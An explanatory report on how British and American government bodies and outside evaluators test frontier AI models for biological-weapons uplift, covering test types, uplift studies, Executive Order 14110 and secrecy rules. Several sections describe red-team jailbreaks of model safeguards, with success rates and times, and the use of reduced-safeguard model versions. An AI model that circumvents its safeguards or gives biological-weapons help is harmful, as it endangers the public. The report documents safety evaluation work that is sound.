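# Government Classified and Restricted-Access Testing of Frontier AI Models for Biological Risk

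## What governments test for and the kinds of secrecy they apply

Since 2023, the British and American governments have tested advanced AI models to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. They concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They often test a model before its public release, which requires the developer's agreement. Some of the results become public, but governments and companies withhold much of the rest, under arrangements ranging from formal classification to simply choosing not to publish.

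The main bodies are these:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute; until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) is a government organisation of roughly 100 people, who come, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.
- Its American counterpart belongs to the standards agency NIST and has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and since then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
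- The TRAINS Taskforce, which the NIST centre convenes, brings together experts on AI and national security from across the US government.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.
- SecureBio, an evaluator outside government, builds biological tests and runs them on models, some of them before release.

### The feared outcome

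The fear is that a model will help someone complete a step at which they would otherwise have failed. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists terrorist groups, lone attackers and states as possible misusers. Several specialists interviewed by the paper cited Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Unlike sarin, which is a chemical, an infectious agent could spread from the people it first reaches to others.

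Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up NIST's testing of models for national security and then moved to the research organisation RAND, said on a RAND podcast (2026) that a model could add to the danger in three ways. It could lower the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a weapon, help someone get round the controls on materials, or help design an agent that does not exist in nature. A novice presumably gains most from coaching, and a trained biologist from help with design. It is unsettled which of the two matters more. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* offers the guess that the first offenders will be people who were already almost capable and got a little extra help.

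Nobody has identified a single threshold at which a model becomes dangerous in biology. In computer security, a model can find and exploit a weakness entirely on computers, whereas a would-be biological attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* therefore predicts that danger will emerge along a spectrum of "uplift", the help a model adds to what a person could do without it. Evaluators assess uplift with several kinds of test, which differ considerably in cost and realism.

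### Four kinds of test

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK's AISI listed four methods: question sets, expert attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and tests of AI agents. A developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still uses this division, sorting its biological evidence into knowledge, agentic, refusal and human-uplift results. Question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do or help a person do. A safeguard test shows whether the model's protections stop harmful requests.

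Question sets take the fewest resources to run. The evaluator needs questions that the model has not seen, a group of experts to set a baseline, and a reliable way to mark the answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a private biology set of more than 280 open-ended questions on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored roughly 60% above that baseline. Tests of this kind produce a percentage that can be compared with a human percentage, and they are easy to repeat on the next model.

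The questions have to stay private because a model trained on the answers may simply reproduce them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses public question sets, private sets on dual-use skills (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) and private sets that map directly to harmful agents or to stand-ins for them. Scale AI and the NIST centre built a chemistry test of 600 questions and kept the data private so that no model would have seen it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. For one test of GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public and asked the model to estimate whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

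Long planning tasks and agent tasks are closer to real work. In a planning task, the model writes something like a complete set of laboratory instructions. AISI marks these on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing, and it has had some of the instructions tried in a real laboratory to check the marks. In an agent task, the model acts through software tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a public set of agent tasks, includes designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. For these kinds of tasks, the evaluator needs a simulated working environment, a marking scheme, and often expert graders. *ABC-Bench* ranks marking methods by how many models an evaluator can test with them. It puts fully automatic marking first, then marking by another model if someone has validated it, and then expert marking, for use only where nothing else will do.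 The result is a success rate over repeated attempts, or a grade.

Even a good agent task doesn't test hands-on laboratory work. Epoch AI argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the companies' tests miss physical bottlenecks that sceptics consider decisive, and that only studies of people doing physical work are likely to answer those sceptics.

An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. It can be done without laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical training on coding and agent tasks. AISI had non-experts write instructions for a virological procedure, and the odds of a feasible result were 4.7 times higher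 for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The largest public study in a working laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a less dramatic result. Its 153 novice participants had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got objectives and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained wrong ones. Four of the 77 people with access to the leading models of the day (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%).

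The trial had only nine completions in all, so its results are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means models could have lowered the success rate, had no effect, or more than doubled it. Other results hinted that models helped. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis of all the tasks pooled together, devised after the fact, estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, again with a wide margin of error.

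Researchers disagree about what held the novices back, and the answer affects how long the result will remain valid. One possible explanation is tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues consider it a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 did better. If bad advice was a major reason for the novices' difficulties, the 2025 trial is already a poor guide to current models. Repeating it for each release is hardly feasible, since SecureBio estimates that an adequately sized uplift study costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands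 for building a question set.

In a safeguard test, skilled people act as attackers and look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing or packaging requests that gets past a model's protections. They usually report how long this took. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers got past the first system's protections in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the second. They have found a jailbreak for every system they have tested. An automated form of the test, which takes less effort, sends the model a fixed list of requests and counts refusals. *BioTIER* (2026) does this with prompts that range from basic biology to complex, multi-step scenarios, and SecureBio also uses this method to check that a model still answers harmless questions.

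Capability evaluations need to eliminate refusals, because a model that refuses to answer scores as badly as one that can't. SecureBio has seen newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers had added protections. To measure what someone could do with a model after defeating those protections, an evaluator needs a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of the refusals and filters removed. Filters sit outside the model and block dangerous exchanges, and a developer can switch them off. Refusals come from training, so removing them requires a differently trained version. SecureBio asks developers for versions without either. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the filters off.

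Only the developer can supply such a version of a closed model, which is largely why governments depend on voluntary agreements. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. The UK institute, by contrast, says it sometimes gets a model before release or with different safeguards but often cannot retrain it, and warns that it may underestimate what models can do.

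### Why a score is not a risk estimate

Suppose an uplift study finds that a model enables an extra tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. How much likelier is an epidemic? Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked this through for lone attackers and very small groups. His model has six parameters:

1. how many people there are of a given level of training;
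2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. what share of those the authorities would still catch or stop;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
6. how many people an epidemic would kill.

A capability evaluation informs the second of these, and perhaps the third if the model also helps with planning. Righetti estimated that if a model does both and no further precautions are in place, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without the model. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central figures, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

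Laboratory tests can't measure the share of people who would attempt a biological attack. Using historical cases, interviews and forecasts, Righetti estimates it at around 0.3 per million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and a tenth of that for science graduates. Because the risk calculation multiplies its stages together, a tenfold error in this share makes the final figure wrong by about ten times, even if the uplift study was run carefully.

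Filling this gap requires information about which groups have shown an interest, what resources they had and where they got stuck. Little of this is public. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Police forces and intelligence services probably know more, and the UK institute works with Britain's national security agencies. Governments are probably more likely to classify this knowledge about people than the test scores themselves.

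As a shortcut, some developers assess only how much risk their model adds to that from models already in circulation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes on this basis that Beam's contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models anyone can download. This method doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers, but it also doesn't measure how dangerous the baseline has become.

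### Kinds of secrecy

"Classified" properly describes only material that a government has formally marked under a secrecy system, though people often use the word for all unpublished testing. Other limits on access are controlled by different parties, and breaking them has much milder consequences.

| Kind | Who imposes it | Who may see the material | What can follow disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
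| Classified | Government officials with the power to classify; in the US, only for information that the government owns, produces or controls | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Loss of clearance or job, and prosecution |
| Controlled Unclassified Information (a US category) | A federal agency, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection | People with a lawful government purpose; no clearance needed | Discipline or loss of a contract; prosecution only where another law provides for it |
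| Commercial confidentiality | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | The parties, and anyone the agreement names | A claim for breach and loss of access to models; US officials who leak trade secrets can also face prosecution |
| Decision not to publish | Whoever holds the material | Whomever the holder chooses | No penalty from the decision itself; staff still answer to their employer |

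Controlled Unclassified Information, commercial confidentiality and decisions not to publish are all forms of restricted access. They limit who receives the material but do not themselves require recipients to hold a security clearance. One test can involve several of these restrictions. SecureBio, for example, lets a developer mark confidential business information for removal from a public report, and separately withholds whatever it judges hazardous, but does not let the developer remove unfavourable findings.

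Most biological testing that stays out of public view need not be classified. SecureBio, a private organisation, keeps hazardous question sets under its own rules. The UK institute, AISI, said in 2024 that it keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and that it would publish a selection of results. By October 2026, it described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) sharing its chemical and biological findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, including many people outside any one country's clearance system. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" on subjects including biosecurity.

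NIST announced in May 2026 that its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments". This shows that the companies have agreed to such tests, but not that anyone has run one for biological risk.

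## Executive Order 14110 divides the work among US agencies, 2023 to 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long directive on AI, on 30 October 2023. The order (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023) divides five assignments on AI and biological weapons among four departments. The deadlines below are calculated from the number of days it allowed for each assignment.

| Assignment | Lead department | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
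|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities | Commerce, through NIST | 26 July 2024 | AI developers and evaluators | Not mentioned, but guidance for industry implies it |
| Evaluation tools and testbeds | Energy | 26 July 2024 | None named | No requirement |
| Companies' reports of their test results | Commerce | 28 January 2024 | Commerce, for the federal government | Confidential by law |
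| Report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | The President | No requirement; full text released June 2024 |
| Study of AI and biosecurity | Defense, by contract with the National Academies | 27 February 2024 for the contract, none for the study | The Defense Secretary and four other officials | No requirement; released March 2025 |

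The order explicitly required the Treasury to issue a "public report" on AI and the cybersecurity of banks, but it required Homeland Security only to submit its report to the President.

Much of this work concerned "dual-use foundation models," which the order defines as large, general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example of such a task is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use a CBRN weapon. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, so the definition depends on the model's underlying ability, which evaluators try to measure by testing versions with reduced safeguards.

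### What NIST and the Energy Department had to build

The order required NIST to start creating guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines for developers to use in "red-teaming" their own models. The order defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, usually by people acting as adversaries. This definition is broad enough to cover both tests of safeguards and searches for dangerous capabilities. The guidelines did not cover AI used in national security systems.

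The Energy Department's task was closer to running tests itself. It had to plan and then build evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities equipped for rigorous, repeatable testing). At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could generate outputs that posed nuclear, non-proliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work on "near-term extrapolations" of existing systems, meaning models somewhat better than those of the day. The department could do this work only to guard against these threats, and it also had to develop protections for models.

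Biden's order required the Department of Energy to carry out the plan only as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed. Although Biden could set a deadline for a biological testbed, he needed Congress to fund it. The order twice tells the department to use existing solutions, presumably in part to keep the cost down.

### The duty to report test results

Only one of the five assignments imposed requirements on companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing that it intended to, had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Once NIST had issued its guidelines, companies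 would report tests based on them. Until then, they had to report any tests they had done for a short list of dangers, the first of which was helping non-state actors seeking biological weapons.

This duty required companies to disclose tests but not to run them. The interim wording covered testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for biological risk had nothing to report about it. The duty also gave officials no right to test a model without the developer's consent.

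Biden set provisional thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. The general threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference, but specialised biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and the general threshold alone would have missed them. The order separately required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report it. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

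The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a crude proxy for danger. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the reporting scheme, acknowledged in a 2024 Federal Register proposed rule that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the limits for models and clusters. In its first year, then, the reporting duty mainly concerned models that companies were still building or planning.

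BIS had first sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the reporting of safety test results among the actions that agencies had completed. The proposed rule, published that September, would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above the general threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The rule did not cover models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS left those to "a separate survey", which delayed the part of the scheme that Biden had designed specifically for biology.

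The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing or disclosing the companies' answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. Any biological test results that companies submitted are therefore confidential by law, even if they were never classified.

Researchers at the free-market Mercatus Center argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history, since it exists to boost production and secure physical goods, and demanding information does neither. BIS had a fair answer on the text, because the Act expressly lets the President obtain information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Its case for collecting the results of bioweapons tests was weaker. BIS argued that it needed them to judge whether the defence industry required investment to counteract dangerous capabilities, or whether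 safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. A court might not have accepted such a roundabout reason for collecting what is really safety information.

### The Homeland Security report

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its report in April 2024. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert says the report was issued on 29 April, but the public got only a fact sheet then. The full text followed on 24 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* attributes the release to apparent suggestions from presidential advisers.

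The office gathered expert opinion from Homeland Security, the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and outside evaluators, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). These contributors concluded that AI lowers the barrier to experiments in designing new molecules, and so raises the risk that hostile people will plan and carry out chemical or biological attacks. They also found that some of the chemical and biological models of the time suffered from high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data, as Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported. Getting into a laboratory remained an obstacle for an attacker, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that "cloud labs", which customers operate remotely, could let someone get around this and develop parts of a weapon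 unnoticed.

These judgements describe the direction of the risk but don't quantify how much a given model helps a given person. The office was not well placed to quantify this, because the benchmarks and evaluation tools Biden had ordered from NIST and Energy were not due until three months after the office's own deadline.

Its recommendations on testing included a standard framework for evaluating models before release, with red-teaming by third parties, and a government set of test questions for language models with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", according to FedScoop. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told the outlet that the AI companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

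The office also called for common guidance among federal agencies on "classification parameters" for AI and CBRN threats, which suggests that officials lacked a shared view of what to classify. It proposed that the government train evaluators and red teams on specific high-risk materials, provided they passed background checks or obtained security clearances. This would let some outside testers know more about the threat than the public does, without necessarily requiring all of them to get full clearance.

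The recommendations were not binding. According to Defense One, a department spokesperson told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the office would explore how to act on them through existing coordination groups.

### The National Academies study

The order required the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the US government on scientific questions. The study had to assess how AI can increase and reduce biosecurity risks and consider the security implications of training AI on biological data that the government owns or funds. The resulting book, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), draws on a literature review and expert evidence, including three public meetings between August and October 2024.

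The committee studied AI tools trained on biological data and excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so its report contains very little on the frontier models that governments were by then testing. The committee also used no classified information and cautioned that the report was not a threat assessment. The report is a technical account of what biological design tools could do in early 2025 and does not cover who might want to use them.

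Within those limits the findings are specific. The committee looked at three harmful uses in order of difficulty:

- Available tools could already design simple biomolecules such as toxins, though any resulting harm would probably be local rather than epidemic.
- For altering an existing pathogen to make it more virulent, tools might model some very specific features, but they lacked data and could not capture the interactions involved.
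- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset on which anyone could train one to do so.

Someone would still have to make and test whatever a tool had designed. The committee considered physical production a significant bottleneck that automated laboratories might reduce.

Because the tools depended heavily on data, the committee treated new datasets as the best early warning. It recommended that the Defense Department and US AISI develop an "if-then" strategy. If a particular kind of dataset appeared, the agencies would watch for the capability it makes possible. If that capability appeared, they would assess the risk and consider countermeasures. The strategy doesn't require forecasting progress, but it works only if the agencies know what data exist, and companies and foreign laboratories may keep theirs private.

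In their reports, Homeland Security wanted criteria for keeping sensitive biological data out of public databases that AI could learn from, while the National Academies committee wanted federal agencies to build more public datasets suited to AI, because beneficial research needs them too. Both aims could be met if officials could reliably identify the dangerous data, but the committee doubted that they could. It observed that basic biology advances in small steps, which makes it very hard to decide in advance which information to classify or protect.

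### Too many agencies?

Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, NIST was to build benchmarks for biosecurity, Energy was to build tools for assessing biological outputs, and Homeland Security was to evaluate how far AI could enable biological threats. Energy and Homeland Security both had to consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, who were in short supply. This division of labour is open to criticism. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security itself found that spreading AI work across agencies can hinder information sharing and regulation.

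The argument for dividing the work is that no single agency had the necessary expertise, which is correct. NIST specialised in measurement, while the Department of Energy had the nuclear weapons specialists, whose agency, NNSA, later tested Claude for nuclear knowledge. Homeland Security had an office for weapons of mass destruction, and the companies had the models. The argument is stronger for biology than for nuclear weapons, because the government concentrates nuclear weapons expertise in one department, whereas much of the relevant biology expertise is in universities, hospitals and firms. If NIST had been given all the work in 2023, it would have had to borrow most of its biologists.

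The order had good reason to involve several agencies. Its main weaknesses were that no lead agency had the job of combining their work and that the deadlines were poorly sequenced. The closest thing to a combined assessment was the Homeland Security report, which was due before NIST's benchmarks, Energy's tools or the National Academies study could inform it. Companies' test results went to BIS, and the reporting section didn't tell BIS to share them with Energy or Homeland Security, whose staff could have judged the biology. Homeland Security also did not have to consult the Department of Health and Human Services, which employs many of the government's infectious-disease specialists.

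### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed White House advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

The revocation ended the presidential mandates for Commerce to collect companies' test results and for Energy to build biological evaluation tools. It left in place the legal power behind the reporting duty, which comes from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating that power to Commerce. A later administration could probably send out the survey again without new legislation, although it would face the same objection that the Act was never meant for this purpose.

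Several products of the order remained after its revocation. The Homeland Security report was only advice, so it contained nothing to repeal. The National Academies completed their study, which Fuller (2025) announced in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* less than two months after the revocation. Its main recommendation on monitoring was addressed partly to US AISI, which still existed. Biden had also ordered a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed in October 2024 as NSM-25. It included a plan for classified biological evaluations and, as a separate document, remained in force until June 2026. The Act keeps the companies' survey answers confidential, so that protection did not lapse with the order.

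## The UK institute's biological tests and what it publishes, 2023 to 2026

The British government gave the testing of AI models to one small team, whereas Biden's order spread the American work over four departments. The British team began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and developers choose whether to let it test their models.

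AISI says that 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. By early February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, announced one with Microsoft in May 2026, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and, by The Star's count, roughly 100 staff in 2026.

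The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified a state body by arguing that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. In biology, this argument applies more to intelligence about attackers than to the tests themselves, since SecureBio, which is outside government, also writes hazardous question sets.

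In May 2024 AISI said it was working with "government experts" to assess the capabilities that mattered most to national security, but it didn't name their departments. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists at Porton Down work on defence against chemical and biological weapons, is an obvious candidate, and so is the Home Office, which leads on counter-terrorism. AISI attributes none of the results described below to this partnership.

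In February 2025 AISI replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", which it later said reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". Biology was already within that remit. A year earlier, AISI had singled out chemical and biological misuse and hacking as risks that could cause large-scale harm.

### What AISI said it would keep private

AISI set out its approach on 9 February 2024. It could not test every model, so it would choose which to test by estimated risk. Its rough guides were the computing power used to train a model and how accessible the model was likely to be. It would consider models that anyone could download as well as those behind a company's controls.

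AISI kept its methods confidential and reserved the right to leave proprietary, sensitive or national security information out of its published results. Withholding proprietary information protects the developer, withholding hazardous information protects the public, and hiding the methods keeps the tests usable. When AISI leaves something out, an outsider usually can't tell which of these reasons applied.

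AISI has said that it does not designate any system as "safe", does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model. A company could still release a model after a worrying result.

The statement also contained AISI's first biological figures. Its researchers had asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI gave no human score for comparison. Its researchers and partners had also compared chatbots with web search across several kinds of misuse, and found that both mostly provided the same level of information. Chatbots could sometimes coach users and help them fix mistakes, but they were wrong so often that they might make a novice less capable. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial two years later also did not rule out that chatbots make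 novices less capable.

### Five models under colour names

AISI published its first substantial set of results in May 2024. It tested five language models from major developers, all already in public use, and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The chemistry and biology part had over 600 private questions, written by experts, in four areas:

- basic biology, with answers commonly found in textbooks;
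- advanced biology, which required knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory experience;
- advanced chemistry, with the same requirement;
- automating biology, meaning how to use laboratory robots or outsource work to remote laboratories.

Some questions were phrased as if they came from a novice, and others as if they came from an expert trying to work faster. The novice questions were still hard, because they often contained a misconception that the model had to notice. Models answered in free text rather than choosing from a list, which rules out lucky guesses but makes marking harder.

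For the human baseline, AISI recruited people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete or partial answers more often than the experts or the other models. Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that called for new ideas. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, models sometimes used functions that did not exist.

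The comparison relied on few human experts. Two answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on chemistry or automation, and 11 each answered a subset of the advanced biology questions. In some areas, "PhD-level" performance therefore meant matching two or three people, who may have been better or worse than their peers.

Another weakness was the marking, which AISI did with another language model and checked against human experts. The automated marker rarely passed an answer that the humans had judged incorrect (less than 1% of the time), but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. AISI measured overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Human markers scored 0.8 with one another, but the automated marker scored only 0.52 with the humans. This casts some doubt on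 the finding about Yellow, which depended on the partly correct answers.

AISI also tested the models' safeguards. Most models usually refused direct requests for harmful information, although Green complied with up to 28% of a private set of requests. When AISI used simple attacks, every model tested complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts. To check whether the attacks also made the models' answers worse, AISI asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects before and after attacking them. It found no substantial drop in accuracy.

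AISI gave each developer detailed findings about its own model but did not publish the questions or the models' names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that nobody outside could tell whether AISI had tested the latest versions. AISI identified the models only by colour, so readers could see that one complied with harmful requests far more readily than the rest, but not which one. This kept cautious customers from avoiding that model and people planning misuse from seeking it out. All five models were already public, so the results revealed nothing about AISI's pre-release tests.

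AISI said its research directors and government experts scrutinised the work it published, and that it was building an outside panel to review future papers. Looking back on its first year, AISI said it could not release everything because its results "often contain sensitive material".

### The 2025 trends report

Over the next year and a half, AISI's public work on biology consisted mainly of posts about its methods and joint tests with US AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was much broader, drawing on tests of over 30 systems since November 2023. AISI again did not name the systems. Its charts show the best score any model had achieved by a given date, so readers can follow the field's progress but can't compare companies.

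The expert baselines can be used to convert some of the headline percentages into scores. On the private biology questions, the best models' lead over the experts implies a score of roughly 61%, so they still got about two in five questions wrong. On a subset about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% in biology, and AISI put the best systems almost 90% above that, which works out to a little over 80%. By then, every frontier model AISI tested beat the experts at this kind of troubleshooting.

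Novices often can't describe what has gone wrong, so AISI also tested whether models could advise from pictures. Its questions paired images, such as bacterial colonies in a dish, with the kind of text a beginner might write. The test had three tasks, on which experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. According to AISI, a model first exceeded the expert score in mid-2025, on two of the three tasks.

Models did less well at completing whole tasks. AISI asked agents to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes. The best agents could find the required sequences in online databases, sometimes without being told which ones to look for. But they struggled to complete a design from start to finish, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. Models were more advanced at writing laboratory instructions, and AISI first saw them produce feasible ones in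 late 2024.

On hands-on laboratory work, AISI reported only that novices in its "internal studies" could succeed at hard tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no number of participants, no success rate and no result for people without a model. The link with heavier use is weak evidence of benefit, because determined participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, and anyone who gave up early would have had less time to ask. Hong and colleagues' trial, which found no clear benefit, is much better evidence on the same question because it had a randomly assigned comparison group and reported full results.

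When AISI compared two systems' safeguards, its testers needed much longer to get past the newer system's protections, but those protections prevented little once an attack had succeeded. The slow attack on the newer system got answers to 89% of harmful biological requests, compared with 98% for the quick attack on the older one. AISI cautioned that an answer may still be wrong, or too technical for a novice to use.

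AISI said its tests might understate what models could do because it often could not retrain them, gave them less computing power than they could use, and did not always build special software to help them act as agents. It also described the published biology results as a subset. For instance, it had assessed models against the developers' own danger thresholds but did not report the outcomes.

### What "4.7 times the odds" can mean

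The most widely repeated biological result was that the odds of a non-expert writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus rose 4.7-fold when they used a model. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". A rise in odds is not the same as a rise in probability, and the difference can be large.

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Calculating how much 4.7 times the odds would raise the success rate requires the rate with the internet alone, which AISI did not publish. The table shows the calculation for two hypothetical rates.

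| | If the task is very hard | If the task is moderately hard |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the internet alone (invented) | 2% | 40% |
| Odds with the internet alone | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Odds with a model, 4.7 times higher | 0.096 | 3.13 |
| Success with a model | 8.8% | 75.8% |
| Success with a model, using AISI's interval of 2.8 to 7.9 | 5.4% to 13.9% | 65.1% to 84.0% |
| Extra successes per 1,000 people | 68 | 358 |
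| How many times likelier success becomes | 4.4 | 1.9 |

"Almost five times more likely" is close to the truth in the left-hand column. It is impossible in the right-hand column, since 4.7 times 40% is 188%, but that column has over five times as many extra successes. In the first case, writing the instructions remains hard, and more than nine novices in ten fail even with a model's help. In the second, two novices in five succeed using only the internet, and a model enables most of the rest to succeed. Officials might reasonably concentrate on the models in both cases, but in the second they would also have to worry about what anyone can find online.

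AISI did not give the number of participants either. If the interval is an ordinary 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups, the study must have included more than 200 sets of instructions, though some people may have written several. A study of that size would be fairly large for the field, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Neither column shows how many people could make a virus, because a feasible plan is only one step toward making one. Very few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study completed the laboratory work, with or without a model.

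### Hacking and biology in 2026

By mid-November, ten of the posts AISI had published in 2026 had "cyber" in their titles. Two posts were about biology, both published on 26 October. Titles are a rough measure, but the contents also lean towards cyber. AISI published separate evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI and the American centre, CAISI, also published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI's list of posts for the year includes no such evaluation of a named model's ability to help with biological weapons.

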